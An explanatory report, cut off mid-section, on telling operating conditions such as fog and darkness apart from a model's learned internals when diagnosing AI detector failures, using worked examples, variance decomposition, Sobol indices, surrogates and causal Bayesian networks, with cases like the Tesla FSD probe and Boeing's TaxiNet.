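# Separating the effects of operating conditions from a model's internals when diagnosing performance failures

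## What does it mean to separate operating conditions from the model?

An AI system can perform badly because of the conditions it runs under, what its network has learned, or a combination of the two. Diagnosing a performance failure means finding out which, and this matters because the remedies are very different. Suppose a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks the people in a car's camera images, finds nearly everyone in clear air but misses many people in fog. The operator can stop using it in fog. The manufacturer can fit a sensor that fog disturbs less, collect foggy images and train the network on them, or replace the network with one of a different design. All of these cost money, and some will achieve little if the diagnosis is wrong.

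American regulators are investigating a case of this kind. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, began examining how Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, responds to reduced visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report in Malay Mail, describes nine incidents that may be tied to the problem, one of them fatal. In many of the crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

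Several things could be at fault. Glare and airborne dust impaired the cameras. Tesla had also begun to drop radar from its cars in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* treats that as the obvious mistake, since glare and dust hardly affect radar. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that vision had become so good that radar only made the signal noisier. The software that should recognise a degraded camera image and warn the driver could also be at fault. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to this software might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

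### Conditions, internals and failures

An operating condition is a property of the setting in which a model runs, outside its weights and architecture, such as fog, a camera's exposure time, a memory limit or the template around a prompt. Model internals are the architecture, the learned weights and the activations, which are the values the network's neurons take as it processes an input. Weather can affect performance through either. Fog in front of the camera is an operating condition, but a lack of foggy images in the training data shapes the learned weights, so its effect is part of the model's internals.

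A detector attaches a confidence score to each object it marks, and an engineer chooses the threshold below which the system discards the mark. This report counts that threshold as an operating condition because it lies outside the weights, although most people would call it part of the detector. The classification matters in practice because an engineer can change the threshold without retraining the model. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover some of the objects that a fixed detector misses, for a stated increase in false alarms.

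The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of operating conditions within which a system is meant to work. For driving, the definition from the engineering society SAE, reproduced in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the road features that must be present or absent. The operational domain is the larger set of surroundings a car might encounter. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri) describes how designers select the ODD from this larger set. Its example uses a UN regulation on automated lane keeping to derive a required forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. In simulation, a camera reached 204.8 metres by day but 135.0 metres at night.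 A camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, reached 193.4 metres at night. The designer of the camera-only car can therefore add lidar or exclude night driving at that speed from the ODD.

The meaning of a missed detection in fog depends on whether the system's operational design domain (ODD) includes fog. If it does, the system lacks a capability that its makers specified. Otherwise, somebody used the system where its makers never promised it would work.

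A failure is an output that falls short of a stated requirement. For a detector, the basic failure is a false negative, where a person is present but the detector does not mark them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that one false negative in one camera frame may do no harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later, while the same error repeated throughout the approach to an obstacle can end in a collision. An analyst explaining a failure therefore has to say whether it means a miss in one frame, misses over a run of frames, or a fall in the overall detection rate.

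The usual rate is recall, the fraction of the people present whom the detector finds. With the test scenes and the scoring held fixed, recall is a function of two things, the condition $c$ and the model $m$:

$$R(c, m) = \frac{\text{people found}}{\text{people found} + \text{people missed}}$$

Separating conditions from internals means learning how $R$ changes with $c$, how it changes with $m$, and whether the effect of each depends on the other.

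The choice of measure partly determines the diagnosis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports a test of a drone detector in synthetic fog of graded density. The detector located the drones it still found in thick fog about as accurately as in clear air. Performance fell because it missed other drones or marked them with too little confidence. The loss was also uneven across fog levels. Of the total fall of 0.545 in mean average precision, a summary score between 0 and 1, 0.194 came in the step from clear air to the lightest fog. A test that compared only clear air with heavy fog would not have shown how much of the loss occurred in light fog.

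### The causal chain in ISO 21448

Car makers already have a vocabulary for how conditions and weaknesses combine. It comes from ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). The standard covers hazards that arise when a car does something dangerous even though no part has broken and every component behaves as built.

The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range or a shortage of computing power. It does no damage until a triggering condition, a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. When the insufficiency lies in one element of the car, such as the detector, its activation makes that element deliver an inadequate output, called an output insufficiency. This output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle,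 either alone or together with inadequate outputs from other elements. Harm follows only if the scenario allows it and nobody regains control in time.

For the pedestrian detector, the insufficiency is a poor detection rate for faint, low-contrast figures, the output insufficiency is the missed person, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to brake. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that the trigger is a combination of conditions that includes the pedestrian as well as the fog, since fog on an empty road would not trigger the failure.

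On this account, neither the condition nor the weakness is enough to cause a failure alone. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car that follows another using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. Without the triggering condition, the system works as intended despite the defect. With it, the radar detects the leading vehicle late, and the car brakes too late to avoid a rear-end collision. A radar with a wider view would have handled the second scenario too. Under the standard's definitions, a limitation counts as a performance insufficiency only if some triggering condition can activate it, and ISO adds the word "potential" until someone has established that one can.

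The chain also explains why an engineer cannot choose a fix from the output error alone. Abrecht and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch describe two examples in which a network fails to recognise a stop sign. In one, somebody has put an adversarial patch in the scene, a pattern that exploits the network's brittleness. In the other, the training data contained no signs of that type. Adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on such attacks, addresses the brittleness. For the unfamiliar sign, the researchers suggest a monitor that detects unseen kinds of input during operation.

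The standard mainly separates the scenario from the car, so the camera and the computer count as part of the system, along with the network. Yet a note to its definition of the ODD also includes the car's computing and sensing capabilities among the operating conditions. A slow processor can therefore be an insufficiency in one analysis and a condition in another. Neither is wrong, but two teams that classify it differently will report different causes for the same crash. For diagnosing what the network has learned, it is more useful to separate the network from everything else, including the camera and the processor.

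The chain is also limited because it is qualitative. Even if every trigger were known, it would not measure how much each link contributed. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) observe in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the standard lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new triggers. They propose one that combines a probabilistic model, statistical tests and expert review of suspicious scenes.

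### Two detectors in fog

An invented example shows why that measure is harder to get than it looks. Two detectors face the same 100 pedestrians, once in clear air and once in fog. These are their recall figures:

| | Clear air | Fog | Loss in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Detector B | 93% | 89% | 4 points |

In fog, a car with detector A has a recall of 75%, a shortfall of 20 points. Removing the fog recovers all 20 points, which suggests that fog accounts for 100% of the shortfall. Keeping the fog but replacing A with detector B raises recall to 89%, a gain of 14 points, which suggests that the detector accounts for 70%. The two gains sum to 34 points, more than the shortfall, so the percentages can't be separate shares of it.

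The arithmetic is correct. Detector A misses 25 people in fog but only 5 in clear air, so it would have found at least 20 of those 25 in clear air. Detector B misses only 11 people in fog, so it would have found at least 14 of the same 25. These two groups total at least 34, which is 9 more than 25, so at least 9 people must be in both. Either clear air or the better detector alone would have prevented each of those 9 misses. Any count that credits each remedy with every miss it can prevent therefore counts these people twice.

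Statisticians summarize such a table with main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average change in performance when one factor changes, taken across the levels of the other factors. With equal weight on both detectors, the main effect of removing fog is (20 + 4)/2 = 12 points. With equal weight on both kinds of weather, the main effect of replacing A with B is (14 − 2)/2 = 6 points. An interaction is the difference between the effect of changing two factors together and the sum of their separate effects. Removing fog and replacing A with B together raises recall from 75% to 93%, a gain of 18 points. Made separately, the two changes gain 20 and 14 points, which sum to 34, so the interaction is 18 − 34 = −16 points.

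The main effect of 12 points matches neither detector's loss in fog, and it depends on how the detectors are weighted. In a fleet where nine cars out of ten carry A, the average loss is 18.4 points. An engineer choosing between the detectors should look at the interaction. B's recall is 2 points lower than A's in clear air and 14 points higher in fog, so B finds more people overall if more than one pedestrian in eight appears in fog. If the share is smaller, A has the higher average recall, though a manufacturer who keeps A may still want to exclude fog from the ODD.

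How much of the joint gain is attributed to each change also depends on their order. If the fog is cleared first, the weather accounts for 20 points and the new detector for −2. If the detector is changed first, the detector accounts for 14 points and the weather for 4. Turning this into percentages of blame requires an additional rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages each change's contribution over the possible orders. The rule may be sensible, but it is a convention that the four recall figures do not determine.

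The measurements by Eichenseer and colleagues follow the same pattern, with a sensor in place of the second detector. The camera's range is 69.8 metres shorter at night, and adding lidar at night restores 58.4 metres. If darkness and the lack of lidar are counted as separate causes, their effects add up to 128.2 metres, which is more than the 69.8-metre shortfall they are meant to explain.

Whether a model and an operating condition interact also depends on the scale used to measure the change. Fog raises A's miss rate from 5% to 25%, an increase of 20 percentage points. If it raises another detector's miss rate from 2% to 10%, the increase is only 8 points, but fog multiplies both rates by five. A claim that one model is "more sensitive to fog" than another is incomplete without the scale.

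All this assumes that only the fog differed between the two tests. Suppose instead that the figures for A came from recordings of ordinary driving, and that fog is most common at dawn, when the light is poor. Suppose also that 80% of the pedestrians in the foggy recordings appear at dawn, against 10% of those in the clear ones. In clear air, A finds 97% of people by day and 77% at dawn. In fog, it finds 91% and 71%. Overall recall is still 95% in clear air and 75% in fog. But fog lowers recall by only 6 points at either time of day, and the other 14 points of the drop come from the dim light. Time of day is a confounder, a variable that influences both a condition and performance and so makes the condition look more or less harmful than it is. This is a realistic worry. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that a road-object detector tested in clear,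 foggy, rainy and night-time scenes was least stable at night.

### Two comparisons, and the methods built on them

The example uses two comparisons. Changing the condition while keeping the same model gave the 20-point difference, and changing the model under the same condition gave the 14-point difference.

*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports results for several variants of one detector family on the same foggy images, and then for the same detectors on images that a haze-removal program had restored. In some cases a detector missed a drone in the foggy image but found it in the restored one, with no change to its weights. Restoration regained part of the lost performance, mostly in moderate and severe fog. The cause of the remaining loss is unclear, because restoration can distort edges and textures, so a restored image is not quite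 the clear-air image that a strict comparison would need.

The comparisons are harder with twenty conditions than with one, and harder still when nobody can switch the conditions on and off. Average benchmark scores do not help much. In *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) describe a network that scores well on "person" overall but struggles with people who stoop, because the data contains few of them. They think inspecting a network's internals is good for uncovering causes but too slow to cover everything a car may encounter.

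Several methods help separate the effects of operating conditions from those of the model. Variance decomposition tests a model under many combinations of conditions and computes how much of the variation in performance is associated with each condition. Controlled and counterfactual tests change one condition, keep the others fixed and record whether the failure disappears. Comparisons of many models under one condition help show whether that condition is hard for all of them or whether one model has learned it badly. When several things changed at once between an old setting and a new one, shift attribution divides the drop in performance among them. Feature relevance scores quantify how much each part of the input, or each neuron, contributed to an output or a performance measure. Activation analysis looks for a condition's effects in the network's intermediate values. With language-model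 agents, experimenters keep the weights fixed and vary the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, context, tools and retries. Operators of a deployed language model compare its behaviour across serving software and hardware to learn whether a fault lies in the service or in the weights. A root-cause analysis uses whichever methods suit the case and is complete when a test shows that correcting the suspected cause keeps the failure from recurring.

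## How much of the variation in performance does each condition explain?

An engineer who suspects several operating conditions usually starts by changing them one at a time. She measures a pedestrian detector's miss rate on a clear day. Then she adds fog, returns to clear air and tests again at night. Suppose an invented detector has these miss rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 5% | 10% |
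| Fog | 15% | 40% |

Fog adds 10 points to the clear-day figure and darkness adds 5, so after three tests she would predict 20% for a foggy night. The true figure is 40%. The other 20 points come from the interaction, which she can find only by testing both conditions together. The measured effect of each condition also depends on her baseline. If she had started from a foggy night, she would have found that clearing the fog lowers the figure by 30 points and daylight lowers it by 25.

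Ten conditions that are each either present or absent have 1,024 combinations. A one-at-a-time test covers only 11 of them, the baseline and the 10 that differ from it by one condition. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, warn that such local methods can mislead when factors interact. One alternative they review, the Morris method, repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. For each condition, the analyst computes the average size of the change and its standard deviation. If fog raises the miss rate by 10 points in daylight and 30 in the dark, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. If fog always had the same effect, the standard deviation would be zero. With $r$ starting points and $d$ conditions, the method needs $r(d+1)$ runs, so it can screen out conditions that have little effect using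 relatively few runs.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on stop signs, mainly in a driving simulator. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and performance also dropped when bad weather coincided with problems such as a partly hidden sign. This drop alone doesn't show that the conditions interact, because two separate losses would also add up to a larger one.

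### Dividing the variance

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) does without a baseline and compares averages instead. If the four combinations are equally frequent, the mean miss rate is 17.5%. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, in squared percentage points:

$$\frac{(5-17.5)^2+(15-17.5)^2+(10-17.5)^2+(40-17.5)^2}{4}=181.25$$

Averaged over day and night, the miss rate is 7.5% in clear air and 27.5% in fog. Both are 10 points from the mean, so fog contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. The averages for day and night are 10% and 25%, each 7.5 points from the mean, so darkness contributes 7.5² = 56.25. Adding the two effects to the mean predicts a miss rate of 0% on a clear day, 20% on a foggy day, 15% on a clear night and 35% on a foggy night. Each prediction is off by 5 points, so the interaction contributes 5² = 25.

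| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100 | 55% |
| Night | 56.25 | 31% |
| Fog × night | 25 | 14% |
| Total | 181.25 | 100% |

When statisticians say that fog "explains" 55% of the variance in the miss rate, they mean that learning only whether there was fog would reduce that variance by 55% on average, not that fog causes 55% of the misses.

The share a condition explains also depends on which variation is measured. Each pedestrian is either missed or found, so with a mean miss rate of 17.5%, the variance across individual pedestrians is about 1,444 on the same scale. Fog's 100 is only 7% of that. Most of the variation among individual pedestrians comes from how far away they are, what they wear, how they stand, and chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes to a prompt affect language models, similarly divides the variation in right and wrong answers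 into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the prompt, and differences between repeated runs. Without repeated runs, the effect of the prompt can't be separated from run-to-run variation, so the measured effect is only an upper bound.

Miss rates are noisy too. If each of the four rates came from only 100 pedestrians, chance would add about 3, on average, to each of the three variance components. That is enough to hide an interaction of 2, but probably not one of 25. Testing each combination repeatedly lets the analyst estimate the noise. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had only one observation for each combination of its five factors, so its analysis could not separate the highest-order interaction from residual error.

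### The shares depend on how often each condition occurs

Now suppose that fog occurs in 1% of cases, independently of night, while half of all cases are still at night and the four miss rates stay the same. A factor present with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ times the square of its average effect to the variance. Fog still adds 20 points on average, so its contribution falls to 0.01 × 0.99 × 20² = 3.96. Darkness adds 5 points in clear air and 25 in fog, a weighted average of 5.2, so it contributes 0.25 × 5.2² = 6.76. The interaction contributes 0.99.

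The total variance is now 11.71. Fog's share has fallen from 55% to 34% and night's has risen from 31% to 58%, although the detector is unchanged. The shares therefore depend on the chosen mix of conditions as well as on the model. A team looking for weaknesses might weight all conditions equally, so that rare ones don't end up with negligible shares, but a team that wants to know why performance varies across a fleet needs the frequencies its cars encounter. The relevant figure for deciding whether to allow driving on foggy nights is the 40% miss rate in those conditions, and neither set of shares helps much with that decision.

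A condition that never varies explains none of the variance in performance. If the engineer ran every test at night, darkness would explain 0% of the variance, even if it made the detector miss many pedestrians.

The choice of performance measure can also change the ranking. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) varied the parameters of a simulated car radar. The method needed one number per simulation, so the paper repeated the analysis for the minimum, mean and maximum position error over all frames. No parameter was mainly responsible in any of the three analyses, but the parameters' relative importance changed. For instance, the model of how strongly a vehicle reflects radar had its smallest main effect on the maximum error. An analysis of the mean can therefore mislead an engineer who is concerned with the largest error during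 a drive.

### Sobol indices

In the example, fog and darkness were each either present or absent, so four tests covered every combination. But visibility, sun angle and exposure time vary by degree. Sobol indices divide the variance among such conditions in the same way.

Let $Y$ be the performance of a fixed model and let $X_1,\dots,X_d$ be the conditions, each of which varies at random and independently of the others. $Y$ can be a miss rate, a confidence score or even the activation of a single neuron. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, write the function that links them as a sum:

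$$Y = f_0+\sum_i f_i(X_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(X_i,X_j)+\dots+f_{1,\dots,d}(X_1,\dots,X_d)$$

Here $f_0$ is the overall mean. The main effect $f_i = E[Y\mid X_i]-f_0$ is how far the average performance at one value of $X_i$ lies above or below that mean. The interaction $f_{ij} = E[Y\mid X_i,X_j]-f_i-f_j-f_0$ is the part of the average performance at given values of both conditions that the mean and the two main effects don't explain, and the later terms do the same for three or more conditions. In the equally weighted example, $f_0$ is 17.5, the main effects are ±10 for fog and ±7.5 for night, and the interaction is ±5. If the conditions vary independently, these terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of $Y$.

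The first-order index is the share that belongs to one condition alone:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The expectation averages performance over all the other conditions, and the variance outside it measures how much this average changes with $X_i$. A larger value means a more important condition (Sadeghi and Matwin's review states the reverse at one point).

The total index also includes every interaction in which the condition takes part. With $X_{\sim i}$ standing for all the conditions except $X_i$, it is:

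$$S_{Ti}=\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X_{\sim i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The total index is 55% + 14% = 69% for fog and 45% for night. These sum to 114% because both include the interaction. An engineer who wants to drop a condition from future tests should check that its total index is near zero. A first-order index near zero isn't enough, since the condition may harm performance only in combination with another.

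Analysts usually estimate the indices by sampling, with a scheme that goes back to Andrea Saltelli. They draw two tables of random conditions, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns each. For every condition $i$ they build a further table $C^{(i)}$, a copy of $A$ with column $i$ taken from $B$. Then they run the model once on every row. A row of $C^{(i)}$ and the matching row of $A$ differ only in condition $i$, so the difference between their outputs is due to that condition. Half the average squared difference estimates the numerator of the total index:

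$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(A_j)-f(C^{(i)}_j)\right)^2$$

A row of $C^{(i)}$ and the matching row of $B$ share condition $i$ and nothing else. If their outputs tend to rise and fall together, condition $i$ must be responsible, and this covariance estimates the numerator of the first-order index:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(B_j)\left(f(C^{(i)}_j)-f(A_j)\right)$$

The $d+2$ tables have $N$ rows each, so the analysis requires $N(d+2)$ model runs. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of radio links between cars and roadside equipment, used $N$ = 8,192, which was practical because its model was a set of formulas. With ten conditions, the same $N$ would require 98,304 runs, which would take 68 days on a driving simulator at one minute per run.

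Miao and Matveev used 65,536 sample points for a tiny network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. They consider the method practically impossible for the large convolutional networks common in computer vision. That is fair for their kind of analysis, which treats each network input as a factor, because even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs. But an engineer who varies fog, sun angle and exposure has three factors, however large the network is. The amount of work then depends on the number of runs and how many images each run needs for a reliable miss rate.

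### Adding the model to the table

So far there has been only one detector, so every share has been a share of that detector's variation. To compare the effect of the conditions with the effect of the model, the analyst tests several models under the same conditions and treats the choice of model as one more factor. Call the detector in the example C, and suppose that a second detector, D, takes the same four tests:

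| Miss rate | Clear day | Foggy day | Clear night | Foggy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 5% | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Detector D | 8% | 10% | 11% | 17% |

With equal weight on all eight figures, the variance is 105.25, and the same arithmetic as before divides it into seven parts (with rounded shares):

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 9% |
| Fog | 36 | 34% |
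| Night | 25 | 24% |
| Fog × night | 9 | 9% |
| Model × fog | 16 | 15% |
| Model × night | 6.25 | 6% |
| Model × fog × night | 4 | 4% |

The first row's small share understates how much the choice of detector matters. On a foggy night, D misses 17% of pedestrians and C misses 40%. D is slightly worse in clear air, so much of its advantage cancels out in the averages that make up the first row. The three rows that combine the model with a condition account for 25% of the variance, almost three times the model's own share.

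Large terms of this kind also occur in practice. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three language models on benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and similar traits, while varying the prompt template, the number of worked examples and the randomness of the output. On three of the four benchmarks in their variance analysis, the main effects of these settings explained at least as much variance as the model did. But this comparison leaves out the interactions between model and settings, which were large on every benchmark. The authors rightly treat the result as qualitative and decline to give a precise ratio.

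It also matters whether the models tested are the only ones of interest. If a manufacturer is choosing between C and D, the model's 9% applies directly to that choice. If C and D are meant to represent detectors in general, two are far too few to estimate how much detectors differ, and even five may be too few. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a safety score would rank language models if the benchmark or the surrounding software changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

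Sometimes a model's share of the variation is zero because of how the analyst prepared the data. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) standardised the scores separately for each pairing of a model with a measuring instrument. This gave every pairing the same mean, so the main effect of the model had to be zero. According to the study, this zero is not evidence that the model contributes nothing.

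### A cheap stand-in for the model

When thousands of runs are too expensive, the analyst can run the model a few hundred times, fit a simple formula to the results and compute the indices from the formula. Such a formula is called a surrogate. Generalized polynomial chaos is one way to build it, from polynomials in the conditions:

$$f(\xi)\approx\sum_{\alpha}c_\alpha\Psi_\alpha(\xi)$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for the conditions, $\Psi_\alpha$ for a polynomial and $c_\alpha$ for its fitted coefficient. The analyst chooses polynomials whose products average to zero under the assumed distribution of conditions, so their variances simply add. Each polynomial also belongs to one condition or one combination. A term in brightness squared counts towards brightness, and a term in brightness times tilt counts towards their interaction. The Sobol index of a combination $\tau$ is then the share of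 the squared coefficients that belongs to it, with each term scaled by the size of its polynomial:

$$S_\tau=\frac{\sum_{\alpha\in A_\tau}c_\alpha^2\lVert\Psi_\alpha\rVert^2}{\sum_{\alpha\neq 0}c_\alpha^2\lVert\Psi_\alpha\rVert^2}$$

*Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner et al., 2025) applied this method to two image classifiers for factory inspection. The first classified pictures of aluminium welds as showing a good weld or one of five kinds of defect. The researchers made 1,000 versions of one image, varying the brightness from zero to twice the original, the rotation from −30 to 30 degrees and the tilt from −20 to 20 degrees. They recorded the probability that the network assigned to a class and fitted polynomials of up to fourth order to these probabilities.

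| Source of variation | Weld classifier | Emblem classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.368 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | not varied |
| Brightness × rotation | 0.030 | 0.403 |
| Brightness × tilt | 0.162 | not varied |
| Rotation × tilt | 0.096 | not varied |
| All three | 0.061 | not varied |

Tilt had the largest effect on the weld classifier, and interactions made up 35% of the variance. (The paper's discussion gives brightness and rotation an index of 0.03 each, but in its table that figure is their interaction, and only the table's version adds up to 1.)

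The second classifier checks brand emblems on cars in BMW's factories. For this one, the researchers varied the real conditions, photographing an emblem 100 times under an adjustable lamp, at up to 7,000 lux and at any angle. The interaction of brightness and rotation was the largest term. This finding is less certain than the first, because the surrogate's relative error was 0.23, against 0.057 for the welds. With such a poor fit, some of the estimated interaction could be an artefact of the polynomials. For example, they are not constrained to give the same value at rotations of −180 and 180 degrees, even though both produce the same picture.

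A surrogate can considerably reduce the number of model runs needed. In *Model order reduction and sensitivity analysis for complex heat transfer simulations* (2024), a study of heat flow in the human eye, 200 samples were enough for the indices to settle to within 0.01. But heat spreads smoothly, which suits polynomials. A detector with a confidence threshold can abruptly stop detecting a pedestrian as fog thickens, and a smooth surrogate will blur the point where this happens, even if its average error is low. Some model runs should therefore be held out to check the surrogate, especially near the conditions where failures begin.

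The indices that Bahr and colleagues found have two more limitations. They describe one image, and the researchers leave open whether the indices hold for others. They also describe the class probability on a logarithmic scale, the logit, which the researchers used because polynomials can go below 0 and above 1. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 90%, which might change a decision in the factory, is about as large as one from 99% to 99.9%, which almost certainly would not. So tilt may well have the largest index without causing the most wrong classifications.

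### When conditions occur together

Sobol indices assume that the conditions vary independently. An engineer can arrange this in a simulator, but on the road fog tends to come at particular hours and in particular places. In a hypothetical case for the first detector, C, fog and night each still occur half the time, but now usually together: 40% of cases are foggy nights, 40% are clear days, 10% are foggy days and 10% are clear nights. The average miss rate is 35% in fog and 6% in clear air. Fog's first-order index is now 80%, and night's is 69%.

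The first-order indices add up to 149%, because much of the variance that fog seems to explain is due to the darkness that comes with it. The total index of fog is 31%, lower than its first-order index, which is impossible when conditions are independent. The first-order index is still useful for prediction, since learning whether there is fog removes 80% of the variance, but it no longer isolates the effect of fog.

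One response is to give the conditions credit in a fixed order. Fog gets 80% of the credit if it comes first and 31% if it comes second, and night gets the rest. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable language models' reasoning is, fixed such an order in advance. It put the task and the system first and the amount of generated text last, so that differences between tasks would not be attributed to the amount of text.

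A Bayesian network models the dependence between conditions rather than assuming they are independent. It is a diagram with a node for each variable, arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each node. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) presents a Bayesian network for a car with four roof-mounted lidars and a neural network that detects other cars. Experts drew arrows from weather to the road surface and the light, and from those to reflections. Missed detections depend on reflections, occlusion (another object blocks the view) and truncation (part of the other car is outside the sensor's field of view).

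The probabilities came from counting. If $M[u]$ is the number of recorded cases in which a node's parents had the values $u$, and $M[u,x]$ is the number of those in which the node itself had the value $x$, the estimated probability is:

$$\theta_{x\mid u}=\frac{M[u,x]}{M[u]}$$

Adee divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and estimated the tables separately for each. Largely hidden cars had a much higher miss rate than fully visible ones. Rain made only a slight difference, perhaps because the recordings contained only light rain. The diagram may also oversimplify the effect of rain, because it links weather to misses only through reflections. Vassilev and colleagues note that droplets in heavy rain can interfere with lidar directly.

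The experts' first diagram also left out traffic density. Adee discovered this by searching a separate part of the data for scenes to which the network assigned a very low probability, which the experts then tried to explain. They often pointed to dense traffic. Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of improbable scenes by 25% in the test for misses and by 50% in the test for occlusion, so Adee treated it as a confounder of misses and occlusion. The experts could not tell whether an urban setting also mattered, because the data contained 199,645 highway records and only 863 urban ones.

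Adjusting for traffic density raised the estimated miss rate among largely hidden cars in one cell from 0.79 to 0.95. These cars were not a representative sample of all traffic levels, so Adee recalculated the rate as if traffic were as dense, on average, for hidden cars as for all cars. A safety team with a limit of 0.8 would have accepted 0.79 but rejected 0.95. The correction depends on the accuracy of the experts' causal graph and on the data in a single cell, and some cells contained no largely hidden cars.

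## Does a condition cause the failures, and would removing it prevent them?

A condition can account for a large share of the variance in performance without causing the failures that come with it. In Adee's data, confounding by traffic density made hidden cars look easier to detect than they were. It can also make a harmful change look helpful. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, invent a camera system that detects objects in sun, rain or snow, under low, medium or high brightness. Their probabilities imply these miss rates:

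| Brightness | Misses among images that happen to have it | Misses if every image had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright images have the fewest misses because 82.5% of them come from sunny weather, compared with 60% of all images. But within each kind of weather, high brightness causes more misses than medium. The right-hand column shows the miss rate for each brightness level with the weather held at its usual mix of 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow. For high brightness, the rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%.

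An engineer who saw only the middle column would brighten the images before the detector processes them. In the example, this raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness instead lowers it to 5.39%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two columns. $P(\text{miss}\mid\text{bright})$ is the miss rate among images that are already bright. $P(\text{miss}\mid do(\text{bright}))$ is the miss rate if someone makes every image bright. An engineer needs the second rate to predict what a change would achieve. She can measure it in a simulator, where she sets the condition herself, or estimate it from recordings using a causal graph. Both methods give averages over many cases, so estimating what removing a condition would do for one particular attempt takes a further step.

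### Switching off the shadows

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, pairs each altered route in a simulator with a familiar one at the same location and with the same traffic, so any difference in performance is due to the one planned change. This method works well once researchers know what to change. In tests of a system called TaxiNet, the researchers first had to work that out from a pattern of failures.

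TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A hand-written controller turns these two estimates into steering. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. In many of their tests, the plane started up to 8 metres to one side and had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

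The Berkeley researchers randomly varied the starting position, heading, time of day, clouds and rain. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9% it left the runway. Boeing did not at first reveal which images the network had been trained on, so the researchers had to find the gaps in the training data from the failures alone.

They plotted performance against each condition and found three problems. Two were easy to explain. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, and it veered off the runway at around 1,350 to 1,500 metres, where another runway crosses and obscures the markings. The third, odder problem was that TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but worse under the clear sky at 2 pm. Averaging over the day would have hidden much of this reversal.

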